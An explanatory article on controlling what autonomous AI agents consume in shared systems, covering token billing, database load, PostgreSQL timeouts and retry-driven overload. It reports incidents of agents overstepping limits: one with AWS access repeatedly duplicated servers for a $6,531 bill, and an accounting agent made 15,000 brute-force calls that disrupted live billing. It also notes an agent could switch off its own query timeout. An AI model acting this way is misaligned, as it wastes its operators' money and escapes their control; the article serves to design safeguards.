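# Limiting what an autonomous AI agent can consume in shared computer systems

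## What can an AI agent use up in a system it shares?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through a tool and reads the result. Companies connect agents to systems that other people and programs also depend on, such as databases, computing clusters and paid online services. Suppose a coffee retailer asks an agent why sales in one city fell this year, a case based on an example in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli et al., 2025). The agent initially has no information about the retailer's data. It lists the tables, opens a few with relevant-looking names, samples some rows, counts the values in a column, queries for part of the answer, gets an empty result and tries again. It sends dozens of queries to the same live database that takes the retailer's orders. One query reads five years of sales records and slows the checkout page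 while it runs.

Nobody attacked the retailer. Every query was valid, and an analyst might have sent the same ones over a week. Most of the controls that could have protected the checkout page are older than AI agents. Each limits a particular quantity, so it helps to know first what an agent consumes.

### The agent loop and its bill

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. The cycle ends when the model returns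 a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

Resending the earlier conversation affects cost. Codex could leave it on OpenAI's servers and refer back to it, but Bolin explains that Codex sends everything each time, partly to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data.

Providers bill by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word, and charge more for the output a model writes than for the input it reads. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts tool descriptions and tool results as input, according to its *Pricing* guide. The retailer therefore pays for the rows a query returns when the model first reads them, and again on every later call that includes them. Anthropic also charges $10 per thousand web searches and $0.08 for each hour that an agent it hosts is running.

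These extras can cost far more than the tokens. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications and estimated what each request would cost at public cloud prices. For one application that runs machine-learning experiments, rented machines made up over 99% of the cost, so a limit on tokens would have left nearly all of it uncontrolled.

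Where tokens do dominate, consumption grows faster than the length of the run. If the first call reads *a* tokens and each call adds *g* more, then call *k* reads *a* + (*k* − 1)*g*, and *n* calls together read *na* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per call, 50 calls read 2.95 million input tokens and 100 calls read 10.9 million, so a run twice as long reads 3.7 times as much.

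A run of fifty calls is ordinary. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) reports an average of 46.8 turns for agents working on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and between 11 and 17 for simulated customer service. The example's starting context is, if anything, small. *TokTier* (2026) reports a median context of 86,000 tokens in coding sessions with Codex and 123,000 in those with Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. In another set of recorded sessions, the median step contained 126,180 tokens of old text and 857 of new text.

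Providers soften this with prompt caching. They keep the computation already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge much less for reading it again. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide lists three input prices for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model: $8 per million tokens for ordinary input, $10 for text written to the cache and $0.20 for text read back from it. Applied to the example, they give these costs for input alone:

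| | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 2.95 million | 10.9 million |
| Cost with no caching | $23.60 | $87.20 |
| Cost with all earlier text cached | $1.65 | $4.22 |

Output costs $40 per million tokens, so 500 tokens of output per call would add $1 to the shorter run and $2 to the longer. Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear in the length of the conversation. This is true of the computation, but the bill still has a quadratic term, at a much lower rate, because the provider charges a little for every token it reads from the cache.

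The discount is also easy to lose. By default, Anthropic's cache expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If the retailer's agent waits six minutes for a slow query, its next call has to write the entire context to the cache again. At the fiftieth call, that costs $1.08, compared with about 4 cents if the cache is intact. If it happened at every call, the 50-call run would cost $29.50, more than it would without caching. Chang and colleagues found cache hit rates of up to 99% in applications that only append to their history, and of 1% or lower in some that rearrange it.

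Another remedy is to shorten the history. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a compact version, which loses some detail. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) calculates the saving for a conversation that adds 500 tokens a turn. Resending everything would use about 6 times as many input tokens over 100 turns as holding the context to 4,000 tokens, and about 13 times as many over 200. Very long prompts can also cost more per token. OpenAI's price list for *GPT-6 Astra* doubles the input rate once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which the run in the example would do at its 133rd call.

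### Three kinds of resource

Some resources, such as processor time, are shared moment by moment. If the agent's query takes most of the database server's processors, everyone else's queries slow down, but the capacity returns as soon as the agent's query stops. Unused processor time can't be saved for later, so a limit on the agent's daily total would do little to protect the shop's checkout page. A ceiling on the agent's share at each moment, or a guaranteed minimum for the shop, does protect it.

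An agent can also use up memory, which is harder to take back from a running program. Red Hat's *Distribution models of system sources* describes ways to divide such resources in Linux. An administrator can cap what a group of programs uses, protect an amount for it, or allocate an amount to it exclusively. Caps can add up to more than the machine has, so the machine can run out even when every group stays under its cap. Exclusive allocation prevents this, but it leaves capacity idle whenever the group doesn't need it. With agents, the waste could be large. Chang and colleagues found that the isolated environments in which agents run their commands had a median peak of about 0.8 GB of memory, while the largest reached 28 GB during compilation and testing. Setting aside 28 GB for every session would leave most of it unused, but 1 GB would be too little for the heavy sessions, which would stop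 partway through their work.

Connections, locks and rented machines can be unavailable to others for as long as an agent holds them, even if the agent is idle. The database system PostgreSQL typically accepts 100 connections at once by default and reserves the last few for administrators. Once the ordinary slots are full, the retailer's checkout program cannot connect, even if every existing connection is doing nothing. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent issued 100 tool calls in parallel in a single turn. If each call had opened its own connection, they would have taken every ordinary slot on a PostgreSQL server with default settings.

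A lock marks a table or row as in use, so conflicting operations have to wait. Giurgiu and Nidd (2025), in *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads*, argue that hundreds of simultaneous small queries about a database's structure would queue for locks on its internal catalogue. They offer no measurements, so the claim is best read as a plausible warning. The evidence that agents hold resources for a long time is firmer. In the production records that Chang and colleagues studied, sessions kept their state in place while waiting minutes to hours between steps. A limit on processor use doesn't prevent this, because waiting takes almost no processor time. Held resources need a cap on how many one user may have at once and a limit on how long each may stay open.

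Stopping an agent does not recover the money it has spent, and calls used from a monthly allowance are not restored until the next month. A rate limit gives weak protection for these resources, because an agent limited to $1 a minute can still spend $1,440 in a day. The limit has to apply to the running total, and the system has to check that total before the agent spends more.

One query can use all three kinds of resource, so a cap on one does not limit the others. The retailer's five-year scan occupies processors and holds a connection, and it also costs money if the data sits with a provider that charges per query.

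### The basic controls

A *timeout* limits how long one action may run before the system cancels it. The Codex tool for running commands accepts a timeout with each command, and Ma and colleagues limited every tool call in their tests to 600 seconds. Anthropic's prompt cache lasts half that long by default, so a query can finish well within its timeout but after the cache has expired, which makes the next model call expensive.

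A *budget* limits the total that an agent or task may use, counted in money, tokens, calls or machine time. A *quota* is a limit that a system's owner sets on what one account, project or user may hold or use, and a *rate limit* is a quota on use per unit of time. Budgets and quotas can count the same things, but agents with separate budgets can share a quota. Ten agents on one account can each stay within budget and together exhaust the account's quota.

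Google Cloud divides its quotas into rate quotas, allocation quotas on resources such as the number of virtual machines in a project, and concurrent quotas on how many operations run at the same time. None of these directly limits spending. All the applications in a project share its quotas. If the retailer runs its agent and its web shop in the same project, the quotas protect Google's other customers, but the agent can still use up the quota the shop needs.

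A *hard limit* stops further use, while a *soft limit* only triggers a warning. Most Google Cloud quotas are hard limits. When a program tries to exceed one, the system blocks access and the task fails. An e-mail to the finance department when spending reaches 80% of the monthly budget is a soft limit, and it prevents overspending only if somebody responds in time.

*Admission control* means deciding whether to run, queue or refuse a task before it starts. A *preflight estimate*, which predicts how much an action will consume before it runs, improves that decision. Anthropic offers a service that counts a request's input tokens in advance, but the rest of the price depends on how much the model writes in reply. Liu and colleagues propose giving the agent such estimates for database queries so that it can ask for less.

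### How much load agents put on databases

Liu and colleagues measured agents' use of databases in two studies. The first tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on BIRD, a benchmark of plain-language questions that a model must answer by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. In one setup, several agents attempted a question independently and another agent picked one of their solutions. In the other, a single agent kept sending queries until it accepted the result. Success rose with the number of requests, by between 14% and 70%.

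The parallel attempts repeated much of the same work. A database turns each query into a plan, a tree of steps such as reading a table, filtering its rows and joining them to another table. Liu and colleagues collected the plans from 50 attempts by GPT-4o-mini at each problem and found that distinct pieces often made up less than 10–20% of the total. A database that detected the repeats could compute each piece once and answer every query with less computation, without refusing any. However, 50 attempts by one model at the same problem are close to the best possible case for overlap, and the count gives a trivial piece the same weight as one that takes a lot of computation.

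Production data show a similar pattern. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 queries from a commercial search agent and found that 27% of the distinct queries recurred, making up 67.3% of all search calls. In their test, caching earlier results removed 35.2% of the redundant calls.

The second study by Liu and colleagues was closer to the retailer's problem. Each of 22 tasks required an agent to combine data from two separate databases, for instance to clean up customer records in one and match them with users' votes in the other. OpenAI's o3 model attempted every task twice, which gave 44 traces (step-by-step records of a run), and about half of them ended in a correct answer. The researchers labelled each action by hand. They then collected 44 more traces in which the prompt contained a hint from a human expert, such as which column held the relevant information. The mean counts per trace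 were these:

| What the agent did | With hints | Without hints | Fall due to hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent an SQL query of any kind | 10.38 | 12.67 | 18.1% |
| Looked through the tables | 2.95 | 3.44 | 14.2% |
| Examined particular columns | 2.57 | 3.56 | 27.7% |
| Tried out a part of the answer | 2.71 | 4.28 | 36.6% |
| Tried the whole answer | 1.05 | 1.26 | 16.6% |

Without hints, the average trace contained seven exploratory steps and just over one attempt at the whole answer. Exploration came mostly at the start but continued throughout, so a database cannot treat an agent's first few queries as the unimportant ones.

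The 18.1% fall is a modest saving from a small experiment, and a later experiment qualifies it. Ma and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested three newer models on 104 questions that each required data from several databases. The agents averaged 9.2 to 10.3 database queries per question, close to the earlier figure, and 16 to 31 calls to the model. Removing the hints changed the number of tool calls by less than 1.5 in either direction. Removing the description of the tables as well added between 3 and 9 calls. The hints in this experiment mostly described flaws in the data, whereas those in the earlier one could indicate where to look. Hints therefore probably save queries when they help an agent locate data, but may not when they describe what is wrong with it.

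These figures are for one agent at a time, and mostly for reading data. At Neon, a hosted database service, Liu and colleagues observed agents creating 20 times as many branches (copies of the database for trying out changes) as people did, and undoing changes 50 times as often. Fan-out, in which one agent starts many others, multiplies the load. On its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic reports tests in which the model coordinated hundreds of subagents and sometimes more than a thousand. At the 12.67 queries per trace that Liu and colleagues recorded, a thousand subagents would send a database more than 12,000 queries for one user.

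Some of this querying is useful, because exploratory queries are how an agent learns what the data contains. In the BIRD tests, additional requests led to more correct answers, and a cap of ten queries per task would have cut short an average o3 run, with or without hints. In a dataset on US government spending used by Ma and colleagues, the identifiers that link the tables were corrupted in ways that an agent could find only by checking row by row. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls per attempt with a hint about the corruption and 39.4 without it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 48.9 and 22.7. Without the hint, the agents never noticed the problem and returned wrong answers, although a dashboard of database load would have shown an improvement.

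More activity does not always produce better results. Across the 104 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made nearly twice as many model calls as GPT-5.5 and cost more ($705 against $484), but was right less often (48% of the time against 57%). GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and computed the answer, while Claude took many small steps. A limit on the number of calls would have counted each of those programs as one action, however much work it gave the database.

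Spending was also concentrated on the questions where the agents succeeded least. Ten questions about software vulnerabilities, which required cleaning and matching 95 MB of free text, took 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's spending, and it answered 8% of them correctly. A spending limit per question would have saved much of that money and lost few correct answers. The same limit would have lost more correct answers on the government-spending questions, which were also among the most expensive but were answered correctly about a third of the time.

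## How have agents overspent in practice?

The agents in those experiments spent money on questions that somebody had asked. In three incidents from 2026, most of the consumption instead came from the agent, or the program that runs it, repeatedly retrying after something failed.

### Machines that multiplied

DN42 is a hobbyists' network that works like a small private internet, and most of its members connect to it with small rented servers. In May 2026 somebody gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning the network's ports to find out what services its computers offer. *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes what followed. On 9 May, a user called JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the site where DN42's members manage their shared files.

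According to InfoQ (2026), the agent decided it needed five machines, each with 48 processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection, along with load balancers to distribute the traffic. Its target was to scan at 20 Gbps with capacity to spare, although one of those machines could send data faster than that. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. A complete scan would have been impossible even with more bandwidth. Lan Tian discusses how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2^120 addresses. At 30 million probes a second, about the most that 20 Gbps can carry, this would take more than 10^21 years.

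Most of the bill probably came from duplicate infrastructure rather than the oversized plan. The agent had listed its machines in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates whatever the template describes. When the deployment ran into errors, the agent submitted the template again, and each attempt created more machines and load balancers. Cross attributes most of the cost to these duplicates. He confuses Lan Tian with the agent's operator, so the details in his article deserve some caution, but InfoQ also reports that the agent repeatedly duplicated its infrastructure.

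Members of DN42 tried to stop the agent by giving it misleading information and by using tarpits, which feed an automated reader endless text to keep it busy. The agent continued until the operator shut it down after 24 hours, according to Lan Tian. AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30 and later reduced the bill to $1,894. Cross reports that the agent had no spending ceiling and no limit on how often it could repeat a failed deployment.

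### A missing value in a ledger

A second agent, at a global financial-services provider, spent about eight times as much in under an hour. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* without naming the company.

The company used the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, and let it read and write directly in the billing databases. A tool the agent called failed to format a record containing a corrupted null, the marker that databases use for a missing value. The agent kept trying to find a correction by brute force, where a well-built conventional program would have stopped or passed the record to a person. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions before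 anyone caught it. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the same total. Because the company is anonymous, outsiders can't check the case any further.

These figures work out to more than four calls a second at roughly $3.33 each, which is a lot for a language model call. At Claude Fable 5.2's ordinary input price of $8 per million tokens, $3.33 would buy more than 400,000 tokens. Either the calls had very long prompts, or the company was also paying for something that a token budget would have missed, such as a cloud service that charges per query.

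Churchill argues that the company had no limit that would stop the agent, and that a spending dashboard would not have replaced one. Nobody had told the agent the maximum number of attempts to make, or to hand over a record it couldn't fix.

### A coding agent that kept restarting

The customer in the third incident did have a hard limit. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT-5.6* (2026), a Codex user reports losing an entire usage allowance on 29 July. The user's logs showed 25,000 calls and 76 restarts in one session that produced no results.

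On a day when a user ran Codex heavily, with several subagents working on programming tasks and reviews, the application became so slow that the computer was barely usable. Its window repeatedly went blank or restarted, and at one point the application prompted the user to log out and sign in again. After reading the logs, the user suspected a loop involving compaction, the process Codex uses to shorten a long history. If the program restarts before it can use the shortened history, it may have to produce it again and never get past that point.

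This diagnosis is the user's own and may be tentative, since the post's title ends in a question mark. If it is right, the fault lay in the ordinary program that assembles the language model's prompts and calls it, so better judgement by the model would not have helped. The loop stopped only when it had used up the user's allowance, which left none for other work.

### A catalog of 110 reports

Three cases are too few to show whether such failures are common or what usually causes them. Khan (2026) assembled a larger collection in *Token Budgets* to accompany budget-enforcing software. The collection's 110 entries cover 2023 to April 2026 and come from 21 projects, nearly all of them tools for building or running agents. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun. The other 47 are supporting evidence: 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that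 a limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for a limit, and 5 borderline cases.

The entries come from GitHub, a site where developers publish code and users report problems with it. Khan chose projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) that either offered a setting for budgets, costs or token limits or had a report about runaway spending. He then searched their problem reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". In the first round, a language model narrowed about 950 search results to those relevant to cost, and a person then read the remaining ones. A later round used only a person's keyword search. Khan kept a report if it gave a loss in money or tokens, described a specific cause, or showed that a maintainer had acknowledged the problem.

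Khan labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. A second person, who had not seen those labels, then did the same. They agreed on 89.4% of 113 ratings. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 35% given how often each label occurred. Kappa was therefore 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is a strong result, but it applies only to those four labels. Khan separately divided the entries into 63 incidents and 47 supporting entries, and nobody can reproduce that division by filtering the published labels. The 63 is best read as an informed but approximate count, especially where a user's question could be either a bug complaint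 or a feature request.

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | What happens | Entries | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | The agent or its program repeats a failing step | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost visibility | Reported usage or cost is missing or wrong | 22 | 9 |
| Context growth | Prompts keep getting longer | 13 | 7 |
| Storage growth | Stored data multiplies | 13 | 5 |
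| No budget control | The software has no working limit on total spending | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out | Work passed to several agents escapes a common limit | 11 | 6 |
| Ignored settings | The software silently drops options meant for the model's provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | A file takes up far more tokens than expected | 6 | 2 |

These counts are much less reliable than the labels. When a second rater assigned the mechanisms independently, kappa was only 0.44. The raters agreed fairly well on poor cost visibility (0.78) and on media (0.65), but the other categories overlapped. For example, an agent that retries a failing step and appends each error message to its prompt has both a retry loop and a growing context, and the lack of a budget lets both continue. Khan calls the eight categories exploratory, so retry loops may not be the most common mechanism.

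Two individual entries describe compaction loops in Claude Code like the one the Codex user suspected. In one, the user spent $235 in four days. The other cites at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025, which makes the Codex user's explanation more plausible.

In Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, the component that monitored the agent's history sent up to 2 million tokens in a single model call. A limit on the number of calls would not have caught this, and a budget that added up usage after each call would have detected it too late to stop the call. Mastra had a token limiter, but according to another entry it did not run at each step of the agent's loop.

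A budget can fail when costs are hard to see, even if the limit itself works. A forum post outside the catalog, also titled *Gpt-5.6* (2026), gives a possible example. In 1,054 calls, a customer asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for single chess moves. OpenAI reported and billed about nine times as many output tokens as the model seemed to have written, which was more than the maximum the customer had set for a reply. This is one customer's analysis, but if it is correct, anyone who budgeted by multiplying the maximum reply length by the price would have set aside too little.

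Starting subagents can itself use many tokens. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* (2026), another forum post, reports that by default Codex gives each subagent the full history of the agent that started it. *TokTier* reports a median context of 86,000 tokens for Codex sessions. At that size, ten subagents would together read 860,000 tokens before doing any work, although caching may make most of them cheap. The post recommends a setting that allows only two subagents to be open at once. This limits the simultaneous load but not the total, because an agent can still start a hundred subagents one after another.

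The catalog also contains evidence that limits can do harm. In Pydantic AI, another toolkit, a published example of several agents working together failed because it exceeded the toolkit's default token limit. A maintainer of smolagents, a library in which prompts could grow without bound, said the developers had decided against shortening old steps because "that would introduce silent errors". An agent that loses part of its history may carry on and give a wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a large bill.

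### What the catalog can't show

Khan's catalog shows that overspending recurs in independently developed software. It cannot be used to estimate the share of agents or agent runs that overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for having such failures, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

To reduce this problem, Khan examined a second group of 20 projects, chosen by their popularity on GitHub rather than by searching for cost failures. He collected 3,461 problem reports, read 186 of them and found 63 possible cases across 12 of the projects. This makes it less likely that the main catalog reflects a few unusually careless projects. But only one person classified the reports, and for more than half of the possible cases he had seen only the title and first comment. Even if all 12 projects were confirmed, the resulting 60% would be the share of projects with at least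 one such report, and a popular project with thousands of users can easily have one.

The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Khan does not treat this as a rising failure rate, since the use of agents grew over the same period. The catalog leaves out non-English reports, closed products and incidents that companies recorded only internally, so an accounting agent at a bank would be unlikely to appear in it. This may be why the largest loss Khan singles out, about $2,150 reported by one user, is far below $50,000. That one report accounts for most of the money lost in the catalog, so an average loss per incident would not reflect a typical incident.

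Khan found no case in which software prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. Some developers fixed the fault within a day or two of a report, but by then somebody had already lost money. However, users have little reason to report a problem when a limit works, so the catalog can show how limits fail but can't be used to estimate how often they succeed.

### Which limits would have stopped the losses

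None of the software in these cases had to break through a limit in order to repeat itself. Each retry was an action that the agent or program had permission to take, and nothing stopped the repetition early. A person then had to notice. How much this costs depends on speed, because the loss after an alert is the spending rate multiplied by the time somebody takes to respond. Assuming steady spending and a response after 30 minutes, the delay alone would have cost:

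| Incident | Total spent | Average per hour | Spent in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code user | $235 in 4 days | $2.45 | $1.22 |
| DN42 scan | $6,531.30 in 24 hours | $272 | $136 |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 in under an hour | $50,000 or more | $25,000 or more |

An alert at $100 could have kept the DN42 bill to about $240, provided that the operator shut down the machines as well as the agent. With the same alert, the accounting company would still have lost at least $25,000. The Claude Code user's spending built up more slowly, at $59 a day, which may look normal for a busy programmer. An alert at $100 a day would never have fired, but a limit on total spending would have caught it.

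A quota on processors would have protected the DN42 operator even with nobody watching. The five machines had 240 processors in total. A quota of 240 would have allowed the original plan but blocked any more machines of that kind, while a quota of 8 would have blocked the plan too. A budget that only blocked new purchases would have worked less well, because rented machines keep costing money until somebody turns them off.

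The system should have checked the accounting agent's total spending before each call. At the average rate, a $1,000 budget would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, or a little over a minute. Churchill recommends such a budget together with a cap on the rate of calls. But reconciling a large ledger might legitimately take thousands of calls, so a low budget could also stop useful work. A limit on attempts per record would interfere less. With a limit of five calls per record, the corrupted one would have cost about $17, and the agent could have left it for a person and gone on to the next.

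Neither limit would reliably have protected the live transactions, since a few faulty changes to a billing database can disrupt them. Protecting them requires restricting what the agent may do. Churchill suggests letting it propose corrections, which a person or a separate check then applies.

A limit on each session would have preserved some of the Codex user's allowance for other work. But the same user had run jobs with more calls earlier in July that finished normally, and a cap low enough to stop the loop early would have stopped those jobs too. A limit on consecutive restarts without a result would have been more selective, since a program that has restarted five times and finished nothing is unlikely to succeed on the sixth attempt. The count would have to be stored outside the program so that a restart could not erase it. The session averaged about 330 calls per restart, so a cap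 of 1,000 calls that reset at each restart might never have taken effect.

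## What does a timeout limit, and what does it miss?

A timeout has the same weakness as a cap that resets at every restart, because its clock starts over with each action. Suppose the coffee retailer limits each of its agent's database queries to 30 seconds. The scan of five years of sales records that slowed the checkout page would now stop after 30 seconds, but the agent could run it again, or run ten other queries that take 29 seconds each.

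### How a database stops a query

When a PostgreSQL query reaches its time limit, a timer sends a cancel signal to the server process running it. The process checks for signals at safe points in its work, which it normally reaches many times a second, so the query overruns its limit by very little. The process then abandons the query and returns an error, which Bytebase, a maker of database tools, quotes as "canceling statement due to statement timeout".

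Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. If an error occurs partway through, the database normally undoes the transaction's changes, which is called a rollback, and releases its locks so that programs waiting for them can continue. If the retailer's agent has repriced 9,000 of 10,000 products in one transaction when the time runs out, all 10,000 keep their old prices, and other programs never see a half-finished update.

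However, a timeout doesn't recover the capacity a query has already used. Chaudhuri, Kaushik and colleagues (2007) point out in *Stop-and-Restart Style Execution for Long Running Decision Support Queries* that a terminated query loses all its work, even if it was nearly finished, and has to start again from the beginning. They propose a way to reuse part of that work. PostgreSQL has no such feature, so a query that needs 35 seconds will fail under a 30-second limit every time the agent sends it, using 30 seconds of the server's time on each attempt.

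### Statements, transactions and idle sessions

A query can also hold resources after it has finished. The agent might open a transaction, change one price in a few milliseconds and then wait ten minutes for a person to approve the next step. The transaction keeps its lock on that price the whole time, and a limit on the query's running time doesn't release it.

PostgreSQL therefore has separate limits. begriffs open source's *Client Connection Defaults*, a plain-text copy of part of the PostgreSQL 18 manual, describes these five:

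| Setting | What it limits | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| `statement_timeout` | The time from a command's arrival to its completion | Cancels the statement |
| `lock_timeout` | Each wait for a lock | Cancels the statement |
| `transaction_timeout` | The length of a whole transaction | Ends the session |
| `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` | Waiting for the client's next query inside a transaction | Ends the session |
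| `idle_session_timeout` | Waiting for the client's next query outside a transaction | Ends the session |

All five are off by default. If only the first were switched on, a hundred statements of 29 seconds each could keep one transaction open for 48 minutes, which only a transaction timeout would prevent. The lock timeout applies to each lock separately, so a statement that needs ten locks could wait almost ten times the set limit.

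According to the manual, an idle session outside a transaction puts little load on the server, and some connection-sharing software reacts badly when the server closes one. A company with a few analysts can reasonably leave such sessions open. But a hundred subagents that each keep one open would use up every ordinary connection, so the last setting matters more for agents than the manual's advice implies.

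The manual also recommends against setting the statement, lock and transaction timeouts for the whole server, because they would affect every session, including one that runs a long monthly sales report. An administrator can set them on the agent's database account instead. But PostgreSQL lets any user change the statement timeout for their own session, so an agent that can run any SQL can turn the limit off with one command. A limit on the account protects against accidents, but to enforce it the retailer needs something outside the agent's control, such as a program that rejects commands that change the timeout, or a monitor that uses another account to cancel slow queries.

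### How queries within the limit can fill a database

Even a binding timeout allows a great deal of work at once. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the amount:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of queries in progress, *λ* is the average number that arrive per second and *W* is the average time each stays in the system. If ten queries arrive every second and each runs for just under 30 seconds, about 300 are in progress at any moment, and none exceeds a 30-second limit.

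In an hour, 36,000 queries arrive and together spend 1,080,000 seconds in the database. Dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives an average of 300 queries in the database at once. The law holds for long-run averages in any system where work isn't piling up indefinitely, whether the queries arrive evenly or in bursts.

A PostgreSQL server with the default limit of 100 connections would run out of connections after about ten seconds, some 20 seconds before the first query could time out. If each query runs for 30 seconds, the server can accept only 3.3 new queries a second. Five-second queries can fill it too. If a thousand subagents sent 12,000 or more of them over ten minutes, about 21 would arrive each second, and they would need 106 connections.

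Allowing more connections can make matters worse, since the queries still share the same processors. Suppose each query needs five seconds of processor time and the server has eight processors, enough to finish 1.6 queries a second. If ten arrive every second and the server starts them all, the number running grows towards 300. Each then gets about 0.8 seconds of processor time before its 30-second timeout, so the processors are fully busy but no query finishes. If the server limited how many queries ran at once, it could complete 1.6 a second.

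### When the client stops waiting

Agents often have a timeout of their own, such as the 600 seconds Ma and colleagues allowed for each tool call. If the tool times out without sending the database a cancel request, the query may keep running. AWS's *Dead connection handling in PostgreSQL* warns that the server may not detect a lost connection until a long query has finished. A timeout on the agent's side therefore limits only how long the agent waits, and the query can run past it by any amount.

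In 2021 PostgreSQL gained an optional check for this, which Munro (2021), in *Detect POLLHUP/POLLRDHUP while running queries*, describes as a way to find out during a very long query whether the client has gone. It is off by default. Schneider (2026), in *Postgres client_connection_check_interval*, tested its effect. One session blocked the others while clients gave up and left their connections behind on the server. Throughput fell from 700 transactions a second to about 30. Six seconds later the server reached its maximum of 100 connections, and throughput dropped almost to zero until a transaction timeout ended the blocking session 46 seconds after that. Schneider then repeated the test with the check switched on:

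| Interval between checks | Connections | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | Reached 100 and stayed there | Almost zero until the blocking session ended |
| 15 seconds | Reached 100, fell, then climbed to the maximum again | Fell to zero |
| 2 seconds | Levelled off at about 30 | Low, but never zero |
| 0.5 seconds | Stayed very low | About the same as with 2 seconds |

Little's law explains most of this. Connections reached 100 in six seconds, so clients abandoned up to 17 a second. If the server clears each one after two seconds, about 33 should be open at once, close to what Schneider saw. With 15 seconds between checks, about 250 would be open, far more than the server could hold.

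Schneider suggested switching the check on by default, but Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's senior developers, called the idea a "nonstarter" in a message that Champion (2026) quotes in *client_connection_check_interval default value*. The server has always completed a query that changes data even if the client disconnects, and Lane thought it very likely that some users depend on this.

That is a good reason to leave the default alone, but the same behaviour is risky for an agent. If the agent's tool stops waiting for a command that raises all prices by 10%, the agent may assume the command failed and send it again. If both copies finish, prices rise by 21%. The retailer can enable the check for the agent's account only. The check detects only closed connections, so the retailer should also have the tool send a cancel request when it stops waiting. After any timeout on a change, the agent should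 look at the data before trying again.

### What retries add

Programs often repeat a request that times out. With a 30-second limit, one attempt and five retries take 180 seconds. If a database query needs 40 seconds, all six attempts fail, whereas a single attempt with a 60-second limit would have returned the answer in 40. Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If a tool makes six attempts per call and the agent calls it three times, the database receives 18 queries and works on them for nine minutes.

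A retry makes sense when the cause is likely to pass, such as a brief network fault. Overload may look temporary, but retries can prolong it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes the general pattern, called a metastable failure, in which a temporary problem (the trigger) overloads a system and a reaction to the overload sustains it after the trigger has gone. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the work in a 2021 blog post but considered its claim to novelty overstated, since control engineers and health-care researchers have long known about similar effects.

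*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for such failures. It found 21 and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade fitted the pattern. The study shows that experienced operators have metastable failures, but it can't establish how often an ordinary overload becomes one, because companies publish reports mainly about serious outages and some of the reports left room for doubt.

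An example from the slides by Huang and colleagues shows how retries can keep a system overloaded. A system can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other programs cuts its capacity to 600, requests start to time out, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests continue to time out and produce more retries.

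Huang and colleagues reproduced this with MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three servers. A client sent new records at a constant rate, waited three seconds for each request and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly took away most of the main server's processor capacity:

| Capacity removed | For how long | Successful requests per second beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
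| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |

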